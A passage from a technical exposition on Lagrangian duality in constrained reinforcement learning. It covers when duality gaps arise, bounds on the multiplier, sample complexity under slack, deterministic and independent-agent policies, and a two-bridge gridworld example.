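| Actions with reward 1 | P* and D* at limit 0 | Smallest optimal λ | P* and D* at limit 0.01 | Smallest optimal λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 and 0 | 50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 |
| 1000 | 0 and 0 | 1000 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
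| infinitely many | 0 and 1 | 0, as D(λ) = 1 throughout | 1 and 1 | 0 |

### The gap is a jump

The results in the table follow from the value function v(d), the optimal reward when the limit is d. With N actions, v(d) = min(1, Nd) for d ≥ 0, which rises from zero with slope N. With infinitely many actions, v(0) = 0 but v(d) = 1 for every positive d. The dual value at d = 0 is the value that v(d) approaches as d decreases to 0.

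This holds generally when rewards are bounded, the class contains every randomized policy and some policy meets the limit d. At a slightly looser limit d + δ, that policy is strictly safe, so strong duality holds there:

v(d + δ) = min_{λ≥0} (D(λ) + λδ) ≥ D*.

In the other direction, weak duality gives D(λ) + λδ ≥ v(d + δ) for each λ. Holding λ fixed and letting δ shrink to zero shows that D(λ) is at least the limiting value of v(d + δ). Therefore

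D* = lim v(d + δ) as δ shrinks to 0 from above,

and the duality gap is exactly the size of the jump in v at d.

Slater's condition rules out a jump because it makes v finite on both sides of d, and a concave function is continuous at such a point. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, use this argument for a system with continuous states that must stay inside a safe region forever with high probability. Their cost is 1 at the first step outside the region and 0 otherwise, so its expected total is the probability of ever leaving. They choose between two policies at random to show that the best value has the curvature near the limit that the argument requires, so it is continuous there. As they state it, Slater's condition requires a policy that meets some looser limit, but their proof also requires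 one that meets a tighter limit. The stated condition is not enough in general, because with infinitely many actions the duality gap can be 1 even when every limit above 0 can be met by some policy.

Compactness and continuity also rule out a jump. If the set of occupancy measures is compact, the measures of the best policies for the cost limits d + δ converge along some sequence of δ shrinking to zero. If reward and cost are also continuous, the policy with the limiting measure has cost at most d and earns the limiting reward, so v does not jump.

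The infinite example lacks only continuity of the reward. If we place action n at the point 1/n on a line and action 0 at the point 0, the actions form a compact set. The cost of each action equals its position, so the cost is continuous. The reward is not continuous, because it is 1 at every point 1/n but 0 at their limit.

Changing the reward of action n to 1/√n removes the drop. The value of action n at multiplier λ is then 1/√n − λ/n, which is never more than 1/(4λ), so D(λ) shrinks to 0 as λ grows and the gap closes. But every action with n > λ² still has a positive value, so D(λ) is positive for every λ and no finite λ is optimal. The graph of v now has infinite slope at 0 instead of a jump. Slater's condition rules out both, because a concave function has finite slopes wherever it is finite on both sides. Compactness and continuity therefore guarantee a zero gap, and Slater's condition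 guarantees an optimal multiplier as well as a zero gap.

For a finite process, feasibility alone guarantees strong duality and a finite optimal multiplier. The optimal value, as a function of the constraint limit, comes from a linear program, so it is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces. It therefore has no jump or infinite slope at any limit that some policy can meet.

### Infinitely many states

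The duality gap can be zero even with infinitely many states. If there are countably many states, finitely many actions in each, a discount factor below 1, and bounded rewards and costs, then the set of occupancy measures is compact by Borkar's theorem. Reward and cost are continuous on that set, so the gap is zero whenever some policy meets the limit.

Without discounting, a duality gap can occur even with two actions per state. Suppose an agent in state n either stops, with reward 1 and cost 1/n, or moves to state n + 1 with no reward or cost. Never stopping is the only policy with zero expected cost, and it earns nothing. But for any fixed multiplier, stopping late enough yields almost 1 after the cost penalty. The gap is again 1, with unbounded waiting times replacing the infinite action set.

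The no-gap theorem of Altman (1998) for countably many states covers such processes only if they are transient or have uniform Lyapunov functions, which bound how long a process can run. The theorem also requires other conditions, which the stopping problem must violate.

### Long-run averages

Feasibility is also enough for a class of problems with finitely many states and actions in which the reachable occupancy measures do not form a convex set. The agent maximizes its average reward per step over an infinite run, subject to a limit on average cost. The states divide into two groups. Every policy eventually leaves the first group for good, and some policy moves among all the states of the second group forever. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) consider policies that use only the current state, and prove that if one of them meets the limit,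 the gap is zero and an optimal multiplier exists.

Altman's 1999 textbook covered the easier unichain case, in which every deterministic policy settles into one group of states. In that case, the long-run shares of time that policies can achieve are exactly the solutions of the flow constraints, and linear programming duality applies directly.

An example from Yu and colleagues shows what goes wrong in the wider class. An agent starts in the first of two rooms and can stay or switch at each step. Staying in room 2 has reward 1, staying in room 1 has cost −1, and all other rewards and costs are 0. The average cost must be at most −1/2, so the agent must spend at least half its steps staying in room 1.

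The ideal is to spend half the time staying in each room and none of it switching, for an average reward of 1/2. This satisfies the flow constraints, but no memoryless policy achieves it, because one that keeps visiting both rooms must spend some of its time switching. Leaving room 1 with probability 0.01 and room 2 with probability 0.0102 meets the limit and earns about 0.49. Rarer switching brings the reward closer to 1/2 without reaching it. A memoryless policy can stay forever in either room but cannot achieve the average of the two, so the reachable set is not convex. In a discounted process the reachable set is convex, as the machine maintenance example illustrated.

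To replace the linear program, Yu and colleagues compare the reachable set with the polytope of all solutions to the flow constraints. They show that the reachable set is the whole polytope except for some boundary points, none of which are corners. If the polytope is flat, "interior" and "boundary" are defined within its own plane. To reach an interior point, they divide its shares to get action probabilities, as before. The resulting policy uses every action that any solution uses, so it keeps moving among all the states of the second group and has only one possible set of long-run shares.

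The proof then has three steps:

1. The best reward over policies equals the best reward over the polytope. If some interior point is strictly safe, move slightly from the polytope's best safe point towards it. The new points are interior, hence reachable, and safe, and their rewards come as close to the best as desired. If no interior point is strictly safe, then no point of the polytope is, and the safe points form a face. A best point lies at a corner of that face, which is also a corner of the polytope and therefore reachable.
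2. The problem over the polytope is a linear program, so feasibility gives it a zero gap and an optimal multiplier.
3. At any fixed price, the Lagrangian reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner. Policies can reach every corner, so the dual function is the same as in the original problem.

In the two-room example, the Lagrangian is λ/2 for staying in room 1, 1 − λ/2 for staying in room 2, and −λ/2 for switching at every step. D(λ) is the largest of these, and its minimum is D* = 1/2, at λ = 1. This equals the reward that policies approach, even though no memoryless policy is optimal. If the limit is −1 instead, only staying in room 1 forever is safe, and no policy is strictly safe. Then D(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ), which equals P* = 0 for all λ ≥ 1.

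Yu and colleagues leave open the case of multichain processes, where a policy that ties the states into a single group may not exist, so the reachable set may lack interior points or corners. They also leave open infinite state or action spaces, because their argument relies on finite-dimensional linear programming.

The learning algorithm still assumes Slater's condition. With rewards between 0 and 1, this condition gives λ* ≤ 1/ζ, and the algorithm keeps the multiplier between 0 and 2/ζ. Over T steps, both the reward lost and the total excess cost grow roughly as T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier algorithm in the same setting.

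### How high the price can go

Recall that a strictly safe policy π̄ with slack ζ limits the multiplier:

λ* ≤ (P* − V_r(π̄))/ζ.

In the two-route problem, the safe route has reward 0.2 and slack 0.25, and P* = 0.4. The bound is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.25 = 0.8, which equals the optimal multiplier because v is a straight line between the limits d − ζ = 0 and d = 0.25. In the many-action problem with N = 50 and a limit of 0.01, action 0 gives a bound of 0.5/0.01 = 50, which also equals the optimal multiplier. With N = 1000, the bound is 100 but the optimal multiplier is 0.

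Algorithms use the bound to cap the multiplier, and the cap must be above λ*. If the cap in the two-route problem is 0.5, the agent always takes the fast route, the multiplier stays at 0.5, and the expected cost remains 1, four times the limit.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, make this requirement precise. Let U be the cap and x the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit. Suppose the algorithm guarantees that

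P* − V_r(π) + Ux ≤ β

for some small β. Exceeding the limit by x can raise the reward above P* by at most λ*x, so the left side is at least (U − λ*)x. Hence x ≤ β/(U − λ*). If the cap is below λ*, the guarantee says nothing about the excess cost.

A high cap is slow, however. To bring both the reward lost and the excess cost within an error e, their algorithm needs

T = (4U²/(e²(1 − γ)²))·(1 + 1/(U − λ*)²)

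rounds of dual descent. When the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, they set U proportional to 1/ζ and e proportional to ζ. The number of rounds then grows as 1/ζ⁴, so half the slack means 16 times as many rounds. These rounds run on an estimated model and require no new data.

The many-action problem at limit 0 shows how dual descent can be slow. While the Lagrange multiplier is below N, the best response is action N, which exceeds the limit by only 1/N. With step size η, each round raises the multiplier by η/N, so going from 0 to N takes N²/η rounds. For N = 1000 and η = 1, that is a million rounds. The policy is only 0.001 over the limit during those rounds, so a user who can tolerate that much has no reason to wait for the multiplier to reach N.

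### How much data a small slack requires

Most learners do not know the transition probabilities and must estimate them from samples. There are two goals for the returned policy. Under relaxed feasibility, its reward must be within ε of the best, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward requirement is the same, but the cost must not exceed the limit. Both guarantees hold with high probability, since the samples may be unrepresentative.

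Vaswani and colleagues give the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. The learner samples every pair equally often, estimates the decision process from the samples, and runs dual descent on the estimate with a shifted limit. The table below gives the growth in the number of samples for S states and A actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second row is for a learner that has no simulator and must act in episodes of H steps.

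| Source | Data | Excess up to ε allowed | No excess allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | simulator queries | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Liu and colleagues | episodes of H steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

The second row comes from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026). In both rows, if a small constraint violation is allowed, the problem needs no more samples than unconstrained reinforcement learning, up to logarithmic factors, and the sample count does not depend on ζ. If no violation is allowed, the sample count grows as 1/ζ².

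The relaxed bound doesn't depend on the slack ζ because the algorithm loosens the limit by an amount proportional to ε. Any policy that met the old limit then satisfies the new one strictly, even if ζ was 0, so the Lagrange multiplier needs a cap of order 1/(ε(1 − γ)) instead of 1/(ζ(1 − γ)). Raising the limit from 0 to 0.01 had the same effect in the many-action problem.

To achieve strict feasibility, the algorithm must tighten the limit so that errors in the estimated cost do not push the true cost over the original limit. If the limit is tightened by Δ, a policy that stays Δ under the original limit can be built by mixing the occupancy measures of the best and safest policies, with a weight of Δ/ζ on the safest. Since an episode's reward lies between 0 and H, tightening lowers the best achievable reward by at most HΔ/ζ, the bound that Liu and colleagues use. In the two-route problem,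 tightening the limit by 0.05 gives the safe route a weight of 0.2 and lowers the reward from 0.4 to 0.36.

To keep the loss near ε in a discounted problem, the learner can tighten the limit only by an amount proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ, so it must estimate the cost to that accuracy. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so the extra accuracy requires 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many samples. The quantity (1 − γ)ζ is the slack as a share of the largest possible total cost. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 5 and a safest policy that costs 4, that share is 1%, so forbidding any excess multiplies the bound by 10,000.

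No algorithm can avoid this dependence in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of processes that differ only in the probability of staying in one state after one action. A small error in estimating that probability can make the best policy look unsafe, and rejecting that policy greatly reduces the reward. They prove that telling these processes apart takes as many samples as their algorithm uses, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues note that the lower bound also applies to learning from episodes, because a simulator can generate episodes. An easy process with small slack may still need far fewer samples.

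*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that tightening the limit reduces the samples needed for zero excess from order 1/ε⁵ to order 1/ε². Vaswani and colleagues report that their own bounds are better by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when both results use the same scale for rewards. The earlier bound also depended on ζ even when it allowed a small excess.

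The same pattern holds for long-run averages. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), strict feasibility requires a number of samples proportional to 1/(ε²ζ²), an upper bound of 8/ζ on the Lagrange multiplier, and a number of rounds that grows as 1/(ε²ζ⁴).

### Measuring the slack

Liu and colleagues define ζ as the limit d minus the lowest achievable expected cost. We can therefore find ζ by using ordinary reinforcement learning to minimize the cost, ignoring the reward, and subtracting the minimum from d. Slater's condition holds if ζ is positive. If ζ is zero, policies can meet the limit but cannot get below it, and if ζ is negative, no policy can meet it.

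When the model is unknown, the slack ζ can only be estimated with some error. Vaswani and colleagues estimate it to within a factor of 2 using about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) simulator queries, fewer than strict feasibility of the final policy requires. One way to do this is to start with a rough estimate of the lowest cost and keep halving the allowed error until the estimated slack is at least three times the error. The true slack is then between two thirds and four thirds of the estimate. If the true slack is zero, the search never stops, because no finite amount of data can distinguish zero from a very small positive number.

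In practice, the check is more reliable when it succeeds. If training finds a policy that is clearly under the limit, that policy proves Slater's condition holds. If training finds no such policy, one may still exist, because the optimizer may have missed it or the network may be unable to express it.

Watching the Lagrange multiplier during training is a poor way to tell whether any policy can meet the limit. Cordiano and colleagues note that the multiplier grows without bound from starting states where no policy can meet it. But in the many-action problem with N = 1000, the multiplier also rises for a million rounds, even though a safe policy exists.

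With several costs, minimizing each one separately can overstate the slack. Suppose that one action has costs 0 and 1, another has costs 1 and 0, and both limits are 0.5. Either cost can be reduced to 0 on its own, leaving a slack of 0.5, but the two expected costs always add up to 1. The only policy that meets both limits therefore picks each action half the time and has no slack in either. For this reason, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* defines ζ using the single policy whose smallest slack is largest. In a finite process with a known model, we can find this policy by adding the smallest slack to the linear program as a variable and maximizing it.

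If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, as in a rule that a robot must never collide, no policy can have a cost strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails. The designer can create slack by allowing a small positive risk. In a finite process with known transitions, the designer can instead remove every action that has a cost or can lead to a state where a cost is unavoidable. The remaining problem is unconstrained and needs no Lagrange multiplier.

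## Policies that cannot mix: deterministic rules and independent agents

A strictly safe policy guarantees strong duality only if the policy class can also match the average of any two of its members. Randomized policies can do this because their occupancy measures form a convex set. Requiring policies to be deterministic or agents to choose their actions independently, both common restrictions, removes this ability.

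### The two routes without a coin

Suppose the agent in the two-route problem must either always take the safe route (reward 0.2, cost 0) or always take the fast route (reward 1, cost 1). The fast route exceeds the cost limit of 0.25, so the agent must take the safe route, and P* = 0.2. Slater's condition still holds, with the same slack of 0.25.

The dual function does not change, because one of the two fixed rules was already a best response at every λ. Its minimum is still D* = 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.2.

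Restricting the agent to deterministic policies does not change the dual value D* in any finite Markov decision process, because with the multipliers fixed the problem is unconstrained and always has a deterministic optimal policy. For randomized policies, D* equals the highest reward achievable under the constraints. The duality gap for deterministic policies is therefore exactly the reward the agent gives up by not randomizing.

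Restricting policies to deterministic ones cannot break Slater's condition when there is only one cost, because minimizing that cost alone is an unconstrained problem with a deterministic solution. The restriction can break the condition when there are several costs, for example when one action has costs 0 and 1, another has costs 1 and 0, and both limits are 0.6. Choosing each action with probability 0.5 satisfies both limits with a slack of 0.1, but always choosing the same action violates one of them.

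### The gap as the depth of a dent

The value function of the limit, v, shows where the gap comes from. For any policy class and any λ ≥ 0,

D(λ) = max over d' of [ v(d') − λ(d' − d) ].

To see this, take a best policy for the limit d'. Its cost is at most d', so its Lagrangian value is at least v(d') − λ(d' − d). Conversely, a policy whose cost is exactly d' has reward at most v(d'), so its Lagrangian value is at most the same expression. Rearranging gives

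v(d') ≤ D(λ) + λ(d' − d) for every d'.

The right side is a straight line in d', with slope λ and height D(λ) at d. It is the lowest line of that slope that never passes below the graph of v. Solving the dual problem means choosing the slope that makes the line lowest at d.

The heights found this way trace out the concave envelope of v, which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. Writing v̂ for the envelope, Slater's condition gives

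D* = v̂(d), so the duality gap is v̂(d) − v(d).

If no policy is strictly safe, D* is instead the limit of v̂ from the right, which allows for the jumps described earlier.

For the agent with a fixed rule, v is 0.2 for every d from 0 up to but not including 1, and it jumps to 1 at d = 1. The envelope is a straight line from 0.2 at d = 0 to 1 at d = 1. The gap is the vertical distance between v and the envelope.

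| Limit d | Best safe reward v(d) | Dual value v̂(d) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.992 | 0.792 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap can grow as the slack grows. At a limit of 0 the safe route has no slack and there is no gap, but at a limit of 0.99 it has a slack of 0.99 and the gap is close to its largest. In the earlier one-variable problem, with reward 1 − cos x and cost sin x, v has a smooth dent instead of a step. Its formula is v(d) = 1 − √(1 − d²), and v̂(d) = d, so the gap at d = 0.6 is the 0.4 found earlier.

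Every point on the envelope is an average of points on the graph, or a limit of such averages. The envelope therefore gives the best expected reward achievable by drawing a policy from the class at random once, before the start, and then following it. In the two-route problem, the best draw picks the fast rule with probability 0.25 and gives an expected reward of 0.4. The duality gap is the amount by which allowing this initial draw raises the best expected reward.

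Inside a dent, the multiplier no longer reliably measures how much reward the agent would gain from a looser limit. The optimal λ is 0.8, but raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 gains the agent nothing. Dual descent also never settles on a good policy. Near λ = 0.8, each round with the fast rule raises λ by 0.75η and each round with the safe rule lowers it by 0.25η, so there are about three safe rounds for every fast one. The average over rounds has a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 0.4, but no single round has both.

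### Finding the best deterministic policy

Designers have reasons to avoid randomized policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But ruling out randomness makes the constrained problem much harder to solve.

Suppose one of n jobs arrives, each with equal probability, and the agent accepts or declines it. Accepting job i gives reward r_i and cost c_i, and declining gives zero for both. A deterministic policy is a list of jobs to accept. Its expected reward and cost are the list's totals divided by n. Choosing the list with the highest reward whose expected cost is within the limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case exactly in time polynomial in the input size.

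If the agent may randomize, it does best by accepting jobs in order of reward per unit of cost until the next one would break the limit, then accepting that one with the probability that brings the expected cost up to the limit. That job is the only state where an optimal policy needs to randomize. Declining it instead gives a deterministic policy that stays within the limit, so the gap is at most r_i/n, where i is the declined job.

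According to McMahan, Feinberg proved in 2000 that finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is NP-hard. For nearly 25 years, no one knew whether an algorithm could come close to the best policy in polynomial time. McMahan's algorithm comes close in polynomial time for a known process with H steps, S states and A actions, without using a Lagrange multiplier.

The algorithm turns the problem around and looks for the cheapest policy that earns a given reward. It attaches to each state a demand u, the expected reward the agent must still collect from there. In state s, the agent picks an action a and a new demand u_{s'} for each possible next state s', subject to

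r(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) u_{s'} ≥ u.

The algorithm uses the demands because a limit on expected cost links states that the agent never visits in the same run. A higher expected cost in one state leaves less allowable cost for another. Once the demands are fixed, the algorithm can minimize the cost from each next state separately, working backwards from the last step.

There are exponentially many ways to divide a demand among the next states, and even one such division can be as hard as a knapsack problem. The algorithm therefore handles the next states one at a time and keeps only a running total of the reward, rounded down to a multiple of ε/(H(S + 1) + 1). Because it rounds only rewards, the policy it returns satisfies the cost limit exactly and earns within ε of the best deterministic policy. The algorithm also reports when no deterministic policy is safe.

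The running time grows as H⁷S⁵A·r_max³/ε³, where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With H = 10 steps and S = 100 states, H⁷S⁵ alone is 10¹⁷, so the algorithm is more important as a theoretical result than as a practical method, though McMahan also describes a faster variant. A second version guarantees a relative error when rewards are nonnegative, with a running time that depends on the logarithm of the rewards. With two or more cost limits, even finding one safe deterministic policy is NP-hard, so Slater's condition can be hard to check.

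### When the environment supplies the randomness

In the job problem, the bound r_i/n shrinks as the number of possible jobs grows. The gap in the two-route problem can shrink in the same way if the agent sees something random before choosing. Suppose it sees one of n equally likely weather readings, and the weather affects neither route. A deterministic rule can then assign the fast route to some readings and the safe route to the rest. With 10 readings, assigning the fast route to two of them gives a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 0.36, which cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.04. With 101 readings, the gap is about 0.002. If the reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the rule "take the fast route if the reading is below 0.25" has cost 0.25 and reward 0.4, and the gap is zero.

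Rozada and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*. They assume the process has no atoms, meaning no single state has positive probability as the starting state or as the next state after any action. They also assume some deterministic policy is strictly safe. Under these conditions, the duality gap is zero for deterministic policies.

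The occupancy measures of deterministic policies do not form a convex set, so the proof works directly with pairs of total reward and total cost. For a single decision, it relies on Lyapunov's convexity theorem. If the state distribution has no atoms, then for any two deterministic policies and any weight m between 0 and 1, there is a set of states on which each policy collects exactly the fraction m of its expected reward and of its expected cost. Following the first policy on that set and the second elsewhere gives the weighted average of their expected rewards and of their expected costs, with weight m on the first policy. The combined policy is deterministic, and the randomness of the state replaces a coin flip between the two policies.

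When the problem has several steps, switching policies on some states also changes which states the agent visits later. For this case, Rozada and colleagues rely on a 2019 theorem by Feinberg and Piunovskiy. The theorem states that, without atoms, deterministic policies can reach every reward-cost pair that any policy can, and that these pairs form a convex set. The function v is therefore concave.

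The assumption suits many physical systems, such as the paper's example of a system whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. But the starting state must also be random. If the agent always starts in the same place and observes nothing before it decides, the duality gap remains 0.2 however noisy the roads are, because the noise comes after the decision.

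A deterministic rule of this kind also does not always deliver what the designer wanted. A car that chooses its lane from the third decimal place of a sensor reading follows a fixed rule, but other drivers will find it as unpredictable as one that chooses by coin toss.

The agent can also choose by date instead of flipping a coin. Suppose it chooses a route every day, with a discount factor of 0.5. The second day then makes up 0.25 of the discounted total. Taking the fast route only on that day gives an average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.4. This rule is deterministic but depends on the date, so it is outside the class of policies that depend only on the current state.

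### Two agents who must match

Independent agents may each randomize, but they cannot coordinate their random choices. Suppose two agents each choose A or B once and score 1 if their choices match. Agent 1 must choose each action with probability at least 0.4, so it can choose neither with probability above 0.6. This gives one constraint per action, where choosing the action has a cost of 1 and the expected cost can be at most 0.6.

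Let agent 1 choose A with probability y and agent 2 choose A with probability z, independently. The expected score is

yz + (1 − y)(1 − z).

For a given y, agent 2 does best by always choosing agent 1's more likely action, so the score is the larger of y and 1 − y. The limits cap this at 0.6, so P* = 0.6. If the agents could see the same coin toss, both could choose A on heads and B on tails. They would always match, and agent 1 would use each action half the time, so the score would be 1.

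To find the dual value D*, let λ_A and λ_B be the multipliers for the two limits. If both agents always choose A, the Lagrangian is 1 − 0.4λ_A + 0.6λ_B. If both always choose B, it is 1 + 0.6λ_A − 0.4λ_B. The average of the two is 1 + 0.1(λ_A + λ_B), so for any nonnegative multipliers at least one of the two values is 1 or more. When both multipliers are zero, the maximum is exactly 1, so D* = 1 and the duality gap is 0.4. Slater's condition holds because y = 1/2 leaves a slack of 0.1 under both limits.

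Here v depends on two limits and is not concave, but this shows only when the limits differ. If both limits rise together from 0.5 to 1, the best independent score rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 1, which looks concave. Always choosing A needs limits of 1 and 0, always choosing B needs 0 and 1, and both score 1. At the average of these limits, 0.5 and 0.5, independent agents score only 0.5.

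The multipliers are misleading here too. Raising both limits from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the score of independent agents from 0.6 to 0.7, even though both multipliers are zero at the dual optimum. Zero multipliers would normally mean that loosening the limits does not improve the score.

### The product-policy constraint

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for any number of agents who all observe the state and share a reward. They allow only product policies, in which the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities.

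They describe these policies by occupancy measures and add one condition to the usual flow constraints. For two agents it is

q(s, a, b) · w(s) = q_1(s, a) · q_2(s, b).

Here q(s, a, b) is the share of time spent in state s with joint action (a, b), w(s) is the share of time spent in state s, and q_1 and q_2 are the shares in which agent 1 uses a and agent 2 uses b. The condition is quadratic, and its solutions do not form a convex set. In the matching problem, the condition holds if both agents always choose A, since 1 · 1 = 1 · 1, and likewise if both always choose B. The average of these two solutions violates it. Both agents choose A together half the time, so the left side is 1/2, but each agent's own share of A is also 1/2, so the right side is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.

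Without cost limits, restricting the agents to product policies does not lower the best achievable reward, because some deterministic joint policy is optimal and every deterministic joint policy is a product policy. The same holds for the Lagrangian at fixed multipliers, so D* is the best reward that a team able to randomize jointly can achieve within the cost limits. The duality gap is therefore positive exactly when every optimal joint policy for the constrained problem correlates the agents' actions.

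Their example has one state, two agents with actions 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 1/2, so a team that always matches earns a total of 2. The discounted total of matches on action 0 must be at least 1/8, and so must the total of matches on action 1. If the agents choose action 0 with probabilities p and q, the reward is

2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q),

and each of the two terms must be at least 1/8. The best choices are p = q = 1/4 and p = q = 3/4, with reward 2/16 + 18/16 = 5/4. The dual value is 2, so the gap is 3/4.

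### What the gap does to a primal-dual algorithm

On this example, dual descent alternates between a policy where both agents always choose 0 and one where both always choose 1. Each policy breaks one limit. Chen and colleagues prove that with exact updates the policy is unsafe in every round.

They also give a general guarantee for a gap of Δ. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly drawn round. Its expected reward falls short of P* by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/√T. They also bound the weighted sum of the policy's expected excesses over the limits, where each weight is the cap on that limit's multiplier. This sum is at most 2Δ plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T. The 2Δ term does not shrink with T, so more training does not guarantee a safe policy.

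Their own example violates even this bound. Choosing p = q = 1/2 gives a slack of 3/8 under both limits, and their formula then sets each cap at about 14.7. Every round exceeds one limit by 1/8, so the weighted excess is about 1.83 each time, while 2Δ is 1.5. The error is in a step that compares the algorithm's multipliers with a fixed set. The argument needs the same set in every round, but the proof picks a different one for each. With that corrected, the proof bounds only the amount by which the average over rounds exceeds the limits, and that amount is zero in this example.

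A team can use that average only if its agents share randomness. If both agents draw the same round, they always match, earn 2 and meet both limits in expectation. If each draws a round separately, they match only half the time and earn 1 on average, which is less than the 5/4 that independent agents can achieve.

Chen and colleagues also propose an algorithm without multipliers. When the agents break a limit by more than a set tolerance, they update their policies to reduce the excess. Otherwise, they update them to raise the reward. From suitable starting points, the algorithm comes close to p = q = 1/4 in the example. But it can fail. In a second example, the reward counts only matches on action 0, and the total of all matches must be at least 1.8 out of 2. The primal-dual algorithm finds the best policy in one round, but the algorithm without multipliers never reaches a safe policy if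 it starts with p + q = 1.

### Strong-duality theorems for teams

Khan and Subramanian had reached the opposite conclusion in two papers a year earlier. In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023), they state that the duality gap is zero for teams whose members see different, incomplete information about the state. The agents have finitely many actions and, as the paper states explicitly, no common randomness. They repeat the theorem in a longer paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), and build a learning method on it.

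One difference is that their policies may depend on the whole history, including the time, while those of Chen and colleagues depend only on the current state. This is enough to close the gap of 3/4, because the agents can use the time to coordinate as they would use a shared coin flip. If both agents choose 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, the first step has weight 1 and all later steps together have weight 1. The team then earns 2 and easily meets both limits.

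But a clock is not always enough. If the agents in the A-or-B matching problem choose only once, and nothing afterwards has any reward or cost, they have no history to use. This version satisfies every assumption of the 2023 theorem, including Slater's condition, but has a duality gap of 0.4, so the theorem is false as stated.

If the agents instead repeat the choice with discount factor γ, letting their policies depend on the time step helps in proportion to γ. For γ up to 0.4, their best strategy is for agent 2 to choose A at the first step while agent 1 chooses A with probability 0.6/(1 − γ), and for both to choose B at every later step. This earns a fraction 0.6 + γ of the maximum, so the gap is 0.4 − γ, which reaches zero at γ = 0.4.

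The proof's flaw is how it mixes policies. Each agent separately draws a policy at random before the start. Khan and Subramanian correctly show that independent agents can reproduce any such mixture by randomizing as they go. They then apply a minimax theorem that requires a convex set of mixtures on which the Lagrangian is convex. Separate draws do not provide such a set, because averaging "both always A" and "both always B" requires a common draw. If the proof allows all common draws, the minimax step works, but independent agents can no longer reproduce every mixture. The argument does establish strong duality for teams with a shared coin.

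The same two researchers, Khan and Subramanian, have since acknowledged in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) that strong duality in general requires joint randomization. They show that, with finitely many possible observations, one random draw shared by all agents at the start gives the same occupancy measures as a coordinator who sees only what all agents see and randomizes its instructions to them throughout the process.

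In practice, a shared coin can be a random number that every agent receives. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) works through a case in which two agents must take opposite actions, with both arrangements equally likely. No pair of independent policies can do this. If both agents receive the same random number, each can act deterministically on what it receives, without exchanging messages, observations or actions.

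Sometimes the environment provides the shared signal. If all agents observe the full state and the process has no atoms, the theorem for deterministic policies in continuous spaces also covers independent agents, because every deterministic joint policy is a product policy. The randomness must be public, since noise that only one agent sees does not help the two agents match their actions.

Without a shared signal, an algorithm can still solve the dual problem and accept the loss. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, take this approach for long-run average costs. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the multipliers, and the algorithm brings these estimates into agreement. They prove convergence to an equilibrium, then analyse whether that equilibrium satisfies the constraints and how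 far it falls short of the constrained optimum.

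## The two-bridge gridworld: how expressive a policy class must be

A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can express only some policies. Even if it can randomize, it may be unable to act very differently in similar states or to make a dangerous action rare enough. Paternain and colleagues used a theorem and a small experiment to study how this limitation affects duality.

### Two bridges

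In the experiment, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. It starts on the left and must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal on the right. Reaching the goal earns 10, and every step outside the goal earns −1. The shortest route crosses an unsafe bridge, while the safe bridge requires a detour. The agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. In the usual constraint form, crossing it has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01.

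This is the two-route problem with longer routes. Suppose the short route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 16, with no discounting. The unsafe bridge saves 6 steps, so λ* = 6. The best policy crosses it on 1% of runs and earns 0.06 more than always taking the detour.

Paternain and colleagues ran dual descent in two versions. The exact version finds the best response to each λ with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, treating λ as a penalty for crossing the unsafe bridge, and its duality gap effectively vanished. The other version instead takes a single policy-gradient step, a small change to the action probabilities in the direction that raises the Lagrangian. Its gap shrank more slowly, and their convergence theorem predicts that it only gets near zero, because each policy is only approximately the best response. In both versions the agent learned to take the safe bridge.

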